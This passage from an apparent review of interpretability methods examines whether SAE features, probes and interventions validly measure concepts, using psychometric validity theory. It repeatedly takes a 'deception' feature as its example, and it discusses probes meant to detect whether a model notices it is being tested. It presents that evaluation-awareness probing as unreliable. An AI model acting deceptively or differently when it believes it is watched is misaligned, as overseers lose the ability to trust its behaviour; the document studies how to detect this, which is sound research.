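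The accounts can disagree about the same feature. Suppose a model lied exactly when its instructions told it to keep a secret, in all the texts a researcher has collected, and a feature responds to that instruction. The feature's scores would match human ratings of deception and could be unrelated to fiction, so the feature would pass Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, it doesn't measure deception, because the instruction, not deception, causes the scores. Cronbach and Meehl's approach would expose the problem only if someone thought to test a prediction about secrets kept without lying or lies told without the instruction. For Messick and Kane, the feature might still be good enough for a developer who only needs to flag conversations like those in the collection.

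The causal definition seems right about this example, but it is hard to apply. An SAE computes a feature's strength from the activations, so something inside the network always causes the score, but we would have to show that the cause is deception. The cause can't be a lie that the model has yet to write, because the activations come before the next token. A feature can respond to a lie already in the text, but so can a feature that only recognises false statements. A valid advance warning of deception would therefore need an earlier internal state that can properly be called deception.

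Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show such states for complex attributes. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute, rather than just behave as if it did. Interpretability research might supply the evidence, but in Freiesleben's view it has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition.

Freiesleben's objection concerns benchmarks, which score a model's answers. It is weaker for features, because researchers can change a network's activations and observe the effects. But interventions also require assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often offered scores such as the effect of an ablation as causal support without stating the assumptions this inference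 requires. An audit of 30 papers by two human coders found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

Lin suggests another way to approach the question of existence, by defining a computational analogue of the human construct. The analogue keeps the construct's role in a theory and drops whatever depends on being human. Human anxiety, for example, presupposes a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and nobody has established that current language models have either. An analogue of deception might be a state that represents a statement as false and helps to produce it when someone's believing it would serve the model's task. Researchers could look for such a state, but finding it would not justify attributing to the model the guilt or malice that people often associate with deceivers.

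### Thin networks

Borsboom and colleagues also object that psychology has too few laws for a nomological network to determine what psychological terms mean. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded much of this. They wrote that the meaning of a construct is "underdetermined" when many laws are missing, and that psychologists could say exactly what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws involving it.

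Cronbach and Meehl's own example shows how loose the network of laws around a construct can be. The psychopathic deviate scale of the MMPI, a personality test, was first used to identify hospital patients with a particular diagnosis. Researchers later found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, people who dropped out of high school, and nurses whose supervisors thought them unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl argued that any clinician who knew the test could have guessed these results, so some kind of network must lie behind the guesses. That is fair, but a clinician's hunch isn't a law, and several different constructs could fit the same groups.

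Freiesleben replies that networks in psychology are sparse partly because it is hard to give the same people enough tests. Researchers can give a language model as many as they like. Freiesleben recommends starting from a well-supported theory of how human abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, relate to each other, and then checking whether benchmark scores show the same relations across many models. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, for instance, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for validating them are less mature.

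More tests would help, but they produce correlations, and researchers still need a theory to predict what those should be. The human theory is also about differences between people, which is why Freiesleben compares whole models with one another. A feature's score varies from text to text within a single model, and knowing that people who reason well tend to have good working memories doesn't help predict which texts should activate a feature. For deception, researchers would have to work out most of the predictions themselves.

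Freiesleben also considers that there may be no inner attribute behind the scores. If the predicted correlations hold anyway, they would at least partly justify using the human word, because it would still help people describe and predict what models do. This is a reasonable defence of saying a model "reasons", but it is less convincing for a feature, because a researcher who labels a direction "deception" is usually making a claim about what is inside the model.

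### A scorecard for SAE features

Mechanistic Validity, a website with criteria for judging claims about the inner workings of neural networks, has applied ideas from several of these accounts to SAE features. Its *Case Study* of those features includes a small nomological network.

| Prediction about a named feature | Grade |
|---|---|
| It is active on inputs that match its label | Circular |
| Steering with it changes the output | Sometimes |
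| Its direction promotes related words in the output | Sometimes |
| It is inactive on related inputs that don't match | Rarely tested |
| It reappears in SAEs with other seeds | Partially |
| It has one role, not several that occur together | Open |

The first grade is "circular" because the label normally comes from those same inputs. The fourth prediction is the discriminant one, which for a deception feature would mean testing sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly ask that a feature's description hold for contrasting examples that weren't used to write it, and that it distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

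Overall, Mechanistic Validity places SAE features in the two lowest of its five tiers, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", with a few strong features near the top of that range. These judgements are qualitative, and the site's use of the tiers is not entirely consistent. *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the top tier, but *Case Studies*, on the same site, lists an algorithm for modular addition in a small network as "Validated (within scope)".

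The case study also has a multitrait-multimethod table, but its only entry compares SAEs with different seeds. The cells for probes and for analyses of the network's weights contain question marks. Even if the table were full, it would not meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements, because it has several methods but only one trait. It could show that an SAE and a probe agree about "deception" without showing that either distinguishes deception from fiction.

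The site's harshest argument is that SAE features are unreliable, because different training runs produce different dictionaries, and that this puts a low ceiling on their validity. But the attenuation formula applies to the scores of a single feature, not the contents of a dictionary. A feature's direction is fixed after training, and its scores may be steady across paraphrases whether or not another SAE contains the same direction.

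## Do labels and accurate predictions show what a feature tracks?

A large dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model read the texts that activate each feature and write the label. Researchers usually defend a probe's name by showing that the probe predicts the named concept accurately on new texts. In both cases, the evidence for the name is correct predictions.

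### How a language model labels a feature

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced automatic labelling for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Most descriptions scored poorly, but about 1,000 scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, each accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity.

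Researchers now often use a simpler test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, collected up to 15 texts on which a feature was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what they had in common. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 test texts activated the feature. Half did, at varying strengths, and the rest were random texts that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a version with 20 test texts to compare whole networks. Neurons averaged 0.866 in its sparse network and 0.565 in a small dense one.

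EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with this method would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. It also found that the models' labels resembled human-written ones, so having people write the labels instead might not help much.

Analysts who name latent classes after the fact could test the names in the same way. Someone told only that a class of journal readers was called "educated" could probably guess what its members read, but "wealthy" might have worked equally well. Good guesses show that a name summarises the answers, and several names can do that. Researchers test feature labels this way but rarely test the names of latent classes. But a latent class model gives the rate of every answer in every class, while the labelling model is given only a few texts, usually the most extreme ones.

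### Near misses and weak activations

The test is partly circular because the same feature's activations are used to choose both the texts for writing the label and the active texts for testing it. Inactive texts could provide a more independent check, but random ones are usually too easy to tell apart from the active texts.

A label can score almost perfectly even if its feature is inactive on most of the texts the label fits. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on one text in 1,000, and the label fits all of those texts and 1% of the rest. On a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts, a careful scorer would sort all of the active texts and an average of 49.5 of the inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.995. But about 11 in 1,000 ordinary texts are deceptive, and the feature is active on only one of them, so it is inactive on 91% of deceptive texts. Absorption could easily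 produce a feature like this.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to OpenAI's labels, which required a neuron to be active on all texts that referred to the concept in its label and on no others. Even the labels to which OpenAI's method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

Labels also tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested labels only on randomly chosen fragments of text, the labels scored significantly lower than on a mixture that included the most active fragments, though they still did better than labels for the alternatives to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers guidelines for writing labels that hold across more of the contexts that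 activate a feature. Because a label may describe only a feature's strongest activations, an alarm triggered by any activation may go off on text the label doesn't fit.

A low score is ambiguous too. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that the usual procedure mixes the quality of the written label with the interpretability of the feature. A feature might respond to something simple that the labelling model failed to identify.

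The scores of individual features are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored up to 267 features at a time from each of two models, changing one part of the procedure between runs. For each change, they calculated reliability as the share of variance in the scores that came from stable differences between features. These are the results for the test in which a model sorts texts that activate a feature from texts that don't.

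| What changed between runs | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

This was the most stable of the four tests, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict. This instability did not show up in the average scores, which stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia-160M across four collections of text. Some of the low agreement between draws may arise because most features deserve similar scores, which would leave few stable differences to find. Still, a high score in a single run is weak evidence that one feature has a better label than another.

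### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a high score showed that an SAE had found something a network learned, SAE features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature.

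In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers tested. Only a control scored near chance, in which the researchers replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

The control helps explain the result. A random network still converts each occurrence of a word to the same initial vector, and its layers scramble that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find directions for particular words. One feature in an untrained network was most active on "papers", and its label described the word "papers" in academic, legal and printed documents. The label was accurate even though the network had learned nothing about papers.

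Other labels sounded plausible but were wrong. A feature in another random network was most active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, but its label referred to people or entities with authority over something. Similarly, a feature that responds only to the word "lie" might get the label "deception".

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while in random ones it generally stayed lower. Some features of trained models were active on many different words and still had labels that predicted their activity well. Trained networks therefore have more abstract features, but the average score doesn't measure this. Heap and colleagues say their result does not show that SAEs learn nothing meaningful from trained models.

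The scores of trained and random networks do not always overlap. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer networks in which the scores separated trained from random networks well. Stability across seeds also distinguished the two. Gerasimov and colleagues found that far fewer features recurred across seeds in a randomised GPT-2 than in the trained model.

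Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. This is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was trained without constraints. A stricter version fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and directions. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7.

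### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by a language model. One feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", so it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". A feature labelled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

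A wrong label can still score well on the usual test. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff" but is labeled "coffee", and 49 out of every 50 texts that contain "coff" are about coffee, while the rest are about coffins. A scorer who knows only the label will correctly sort 49 of every 50 active texts and nearly all of the random ones, which seldom mention coffee or coffins. The score is about 0.99. Ten texts about funerals that mention coffins would expose the mistake, but only if someone thought to include them.

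The feature may be easy to interpret, since "the token 'coff'" would be an accurate label. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral without using "coffin". The automatic label was wrong because it named a concept that usually accompanies the token.

Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A feature labeled as tracking discussions of climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently.

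Ronge and colleagues also compared five features from layer 18 whose labels all mentioned coffee or cafés. For each label, they chose ten fitting terms, such as "cold brew" for the one about drinks. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own terms, but only two were.

Some features passed every check. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active when a sentence was more directly about coffee. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so the results don't measure how common bad labels are. They do show that people can't always distinguish good labels from bad ones by reading the labels alone.

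### Two scores that rank every case correctly

Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Klein shows with a short argument that even a perfect AUROC doesn't establish what a score tracks. Let $T$ be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $N$ be the same for a nuisance attribute. Compare two scores:

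$$s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The second score is at least 1 for every case with the target and at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1, for every case without it. Both scores therefore rank every case with the target above every case without it. With surgeons as the target, men as the nuisance and $\alpha=0.4$, the scores are as follows.

| Biography | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
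| Male surgeon | 1 | 1.4 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 0.4 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0 |

A larger test set wouldn't distinguish the two scores, because both would rank the new cases perfectly too. The difference appears only when the occupation stays fixed and the gender changes. Psychometricians call this discriminant evidence. The second score then changes by 0.4, or 40% of the gap between a surgeon and a nurse of the same gender.

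### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein measured this shift in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four pairs of target and nuisance. For each pair and model, Klein fitted each of 70 standard probes to three samples of 2,000 texts. The probes differed in layer, fitting method and settings. In the most strongly correlated samples of biographies, 90% of surgeons were men and 90% of nurses were women, close to the 85% and 91% in the full collection.

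The edits were meant to change only the nuisance. In the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. The restaurant reviews came with versions in which people had rewritten the opinion of the food. In the Amazon reviews, a language model added or removed negations ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). Two language models then checked the edits, and Klein kept those that both accepted, which were 93% of the biography edits but only 41% of the restaurant ones.

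The table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe. It gives the range of their average shifts as a fraction of the gap between the two target classes.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
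| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 probes performed equivalently to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Changing only gender moved the score of one of these probes by 9% of the surgeon–nurse gap and the score of another by 42%, and a researcher choosing by accuracy could have ended up with either. For comparison, Klein's placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

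More accurate probes were not consistently more or less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ran from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model. Checking that a probe responded to its target also did not show how much it responded to the nuisance. All of the most accurate restaurant probes moved by roughly the full gap when an edit changed the opinion of the service, however much they also responded to the food.

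Most of the systematic effect came from the correlation between target and nuisance in the training texts. When Klein trained probes on samples without this correlation, the average shift for the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of Amazon edits. In the Amazon reviews, the correlation in the sample also mattered more than any natural connection between target and nuisance. Negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet when the training samples had equally strong correlations, probes responded more to the first person than to negation.

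The restaurant reviews were an exception. Even with uncorrelated training, the most accurate Qwen probes shifted by 0.02 to 0.28 on average. The shifts for individual reviews were often larger but partly cancelled out in the average. Klein attributes part of this to the similarity between the directions for food and service in the activations, which had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows one will pick up some of the other.

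Klein also tried a remedy that requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. It chooses the probe that best ranks the cases where the usual correlation fails, here female surgeons and male nurses. With correlated training data, this reduced Qwen's average shift on the biographies from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Adding probes that first removed the average difference between men and women within each occupation reduced the shift to 0.03.

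Another test used online comments, with toxicity as the target and any mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. Most of the edits failed the checks, because swapping one group for another often changed what the comment claimed. But the ranking problem also appeared in unedited comments, where the most accurate probes trained on strongly correlated samples tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

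Each of Klein's settings tests one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that passes could still depend on something nobody thought of. The edits are also imperfect. Two further language models judged that 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had garbled the text. Klein tested only linear probes, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not test SAE features. Klein also examined only what a score tracks in a text, not whether the model uses that information.

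### How the choice of prompts affects a probe

Even researchers who agree on the target have to choose texts to represent it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual method takes the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. A prompt can announce an evaluation in many ways, and the method doesn't specify which to use.

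Noël wrote six framings for an evaluation and six for ordinary use, paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one, and placed the framings in all 36 pairs around identical task texts. Two directions built from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, and nearly all the rest was specific to either the evaluation framing or the ordinary one.

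The choice also affected conclusions about how these scores change with model size, on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the scores correlated positively with size for 21 of Noël's 36 pairs and negatively for the other 15, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given pair was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items, so the framing was producing real differences.

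Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which separates the sources of variation in a measurement. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. With one framing pair, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. These figures come from four models from one family, and they changed considerably when Noël repeated the analysis on two others, though the framing still mattered much more than the test items.

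The test items were also flawed, because those representing testing were synthetic multiple-choice questions and those representing ordinary use were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choices" in the test questions and "write" in the user requests. Noël also took the contrasting prompts from one of the earlier studies and randomly flipped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive example. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

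Noël concludes only that these scores can't show whether models represent being tested. Researchers use the same method to build directions for truthfulness and refusal. They could check those directions by trying several framings and reporting the score for each, next to the score of a direction built from shuffled labels.

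## Do interventions show what a feature means?

Interpretability researchers can run a network on a prompt, run it again with one direction in the activations changed, and compare the outputs. If they also fix any randomness in how the network picks its words, only their change can explain a difference. They can come much closer to changing one thing at a time than a psychologist who suspects that anxiety makes students avoid exams, who can't raise a student's anxiety and leave everything else about the student alone.

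It is less certain what concept the researchers changed, and whether the network depends on it in ordinary use. (Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity also asks for something else, since it requires the attribute to cause the score, while an intervention shows what the feature causes.)

### Three interventions on a small network

Besides ablation and steering, researchers use interchange, often called activation patching. They record a value while the network processes one input, then substitute it for the corresponding value while the network processes another.

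Suppose a network answers in the language of the prompt. Let $c$ be 1 for a French prompt and 0 for an English one. One layer has three entries, with $h_1=c$, $h_2=c$ and $h_3=0$ on every ordinary prompt. Later layers ignore the first entry and compute

$$y=h_2+h_3,$$

where $y$ is the strength of the push towards answering in French.

| Entry | Probe for French prompts | Ablation: set to 0 on a French prompt | Steering: add 1 on an English prompt | Interchange: copy from a French prompt to an English one |
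|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Perfect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| $h_2$ | Perfect | $y$ falls to 0 | $y$ rises to 1 | $y$ rises to 1 |
| $h_3$ | Chance | No effect | $y$ rises to 1 | No effect |

Only $h_2$ both carries the prompt's language and affects the answer. A probe can't distinguish it from $h_1$, and steering can't distinguish it from $h_3$, a dormant pathway that later layers would respond to but no ordinary prompt activates.

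### Ablation: is the feature needed?

If a behaviour weakens when researchers remove a feature, they infer that the behaviour depends on that feature. This inference assumes that the ablation removes only the feature's information and that the rest of the network works as before.

Setting a value to zero may not simply remove the information it carries. Suppose an entry is 9 on English prompts and 11 on French ones. Setting it to 10 removes the difference between the languages, but setting it to 0 also gives later layers a value they have never received. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns against treating zero as the absence of a representation and asks researchers to specify a meaningful baseline. Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, which is off on most tokens.

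An ablation can also make a part look more or less important than it is, because the rest of the system may react. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, which can make the region look more important than it is. In language models, when researchers ablate attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the heads look less important than they are.

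A null result is especially hard to interpret. If later layers used the larger of two copies of $h_2$, ablating either copy alone would change nothing, but ablating both would stop the French answers. Similarly, ablating one feature might not remove a concept that is spread over many, like the concepts Mueller and colleagues found.

A clear effect from an intervention doesn't establish what the feature does. Removing a flattery feature would make a model flatter people less, but so would removing a feature needed for all fluent English. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a role, researchers need to say in advance which outputs should change and which should stay the same. For a flattery feature, praise should fall while grammar and factual accuracy hold steady.

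### Steering: is the feature enough?

If adding a feature produces a behaviour, researchers infer that the feature is enough to produce it, at least on the prompts tested. Researchers who extend this conclusion to the network's ordinary behaviour assume that the steered activations resemble those the network produces without intervention.

Very strong steering makes this assumption doubtful. Suppose a feature's strength $f$ never exceeds 1 in ordinary text, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f-3)$. The neuron is always off in ordinary use, but its value is 2 when a researcher sets the feature to 5. Any resulting change in the output is a real effect of the feature's direction, but it plays no part in how the network normally works. Templeton and colleagues' flattery experiment, at five times the feature's observed maximum, could have had such effects. Testing several strengths, including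 ordinary ones, would help show whether it did.

Researchers also need to know whether any intervention of the same size would have had the same effect. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features specific only if neither matched random features nor features left out of the set produce the same effect.

When steering has no effect, researchers also need to check that the intervention could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a model along the direction to which a probe for the model's answer was most sensitive. As a check planned in advance, it steered at the position where the model gives its answer, which should have changed that answer. This changed none of 400 answers, although steering elsewhere changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. The paper therefore called the experiment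 uninterpretable instead of concluding that the model didn't use the information.

### Changing a behaviour without representing the concept

The argument "All birds can swim, sparrows are birds, so sparrows can swim" is logically valid but implausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) constructed a direction for validity and another for plausibility by subtracting average activations. Adding either direction strongly changed Qwen2.5-32B's judgements in late layers but hardly changed them in early ones. However, each direction also changed judgements of the other property. The alignment between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between these directions and those for other concepts. A researcher who saw only that the plausibility direction turned "invalid" answers into "valid" ones could easily have named it "validity".

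A direction might also encode the model's answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for a probe that predicted whether a model would answer a logic question correctly. The models got nearly all contradictions wrong but did well when one statement followed from another. The probe could therefore have tracked the answer the model was about to give, and steering with it could change that answer without changing how the model represents the logic.

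Some simple calculus explains why probing and steering can disagree. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the change in an output $y$ is approximately

$$y(h+\alpha v)-y(h)\approx\alpha\,\nabla y\cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla y$ describes how the output responds to each activation. The formula has no term for how well $v$ separates two kinds of text.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found such disagreements in practice. In Gemma, the difference between average activations barely separated true from false statements (AUROC 0.596), yet adding it still changed the model's behaviour. The paper also tested a range of directions from a standard probe to that difference. For truthfulness, the directions nearest the probe hardly steered any of the three models.

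*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits the effect of a small intervention into the three factors in its title. Across several steering strengths, capacity closely predicted how much the model's output distribution would change. Alignment with the concept is a separate factor, so steering along a direction can change the output greatly without changing the intended concept.

### Interchange: does swapping the value swap the behaviour?

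If copying a feature's value from one input to another transfers the behaviour, researchers infer that the feature carries information the behaviour depends on. The value comes from the network's own processing, so researchers don't have to choose an arbitrary strength. But the inference assumes that the two inputs differ only in the target concept, or that the researcher has copied only the part of the network's state related to that concept. It also assumes that mixing old and new values doesn't create a state the network would never otherwise produce.

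Copying part of a state can break the last assumption. In the French example, suppose a researcher interchanges only the component along the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. The French activations are (1, 1, 0) and the English ones are (0, 0, 0). Copying the French component into the English run gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), so $y$ rises to 0.5. The direction looks like half of a working language signal because it combines $h_1$, which carries the language but has no effect on $y$, with $h_3$, which affects $y$ but never carries the language. Lin and Liu cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that interchange can produce such illusions in language models.

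Copying the whole state avoids this problem but also transfers everything else in the state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an exploratory experiment in which copying whole states had a large effect on which answer the model mentioned next but little effect on its eventual answer. Information that seems to concern a final decision may therefore mostly affect the next few words.

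Steering and interchange are more convincing together. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) applied both to models that answer questions about recorded speech. Probes could recover emotional tone from a late layer, but the models' answers expressed only part of that information. Adding a direction for the tone shifted the answers, and so did replacing the state with one from a matched recording. This suggests that the information could affect the answers but normally had too little influence on them.

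### Information that a model represents but doesn't use

To distinguish the information a network encodes from the information it uses, researchers need to compare what they can decode from the network, what it does, and what happens when they intervene. Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (September 2026) combines these three kinds of evidence to study logical validity, and distinguishes representing validity from acting on it.

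The distinction is easiest to test when researchers know the correct structure. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* used sequences of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. Probes could recover a bracket's nesting depth, its distance from other brackets, and which bracket had to be closed next, but interventions showed that these signals had different causal roles.

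*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar gap for the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have locked in. Researchers could decode the distinction from Gemma's activations, but steering with it did not control the model's choices. They tested only one construct in one model, using numerical answers, so the result might not hold for other constructs, models or answer formats.

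Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined six language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, often ranking human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain this reversal, because it would affect both kinds of text equally.

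Laubrock found that post-training made the answers worse on average. The gap between the evidence for the two classes, $d'$, fell by 0.34 standard deviations. In the two models with saved checkpoints from each stage of post-training, Laubrock swapped internal states between stages. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states at the question after the text transferred the change, but swapping the states at the text did not. At those depths, post-training had therefore changed how the models read out the information more than how they represented the text.

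Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also separated the texts well. The probes may therefore have picked up differences in wording, and the models may not have had a concept of AI authorship.

Laubrock found the opposite change for the truth of negated statements. Probes recovered truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use it in their answers until post-training.

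Another experiment shows how a model can learn to read out a direction with the wrong meaning. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether AI or a human wrote a news text to a model's training improved its answers about newspapers and textbooks, but reversed them on chat messages. On the chats, its answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news. The direction that indicated AI writing in news evidently indicated human writing in chats.

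### Do better labels make better controls?

If a label correctly describes a feature's causal role, turning up the feature should add the named concept to the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from labels that a language model had given to SAE features.

A language model scored each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

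$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three gives zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in nonsensical text.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. SAEs did worse than both. They also did worse at detecting concepts in text than the difference between average activations. The simpler methods had one advantage in detection, since only they learned from labelled examples of each concept. Prompting also has an advantage in steering, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

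Poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. They matched a feature to a tag, such as "baseball", if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well. The SAEs then performed nearly as well as a common kind of finetuning, but still worse than prompting. Even without the filter, steering with the features tended to produce the concepts in their new labels.

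In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the relation between labels and steering more broadly. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE on how well labels predicted its features' activity and on steering under the AxBench procedure.

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In pairs drawn from the 90 SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features, but −0.22 among those with 520, which is not clearly different from zero.

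Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering ability and label quality fell to about zero. Features chosen for strong effects on the output may differ less in steering ability, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

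Given these correlations, researchers can't assume that an SAE with easily labelled features will be good for steering. The correlations compare whole SAEs, so we can't infer from them whether the best-labelled features within a single SAE steer best.

### Several explanations can pass the same causal tests

Causal tests don't necessarily single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm checks whether A or B is true, then rules out the case where both are true. Another checks for A without B and for B without A. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

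The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. For each of two algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping values in both the network and the algorithm and checking whether the two gave the same output. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

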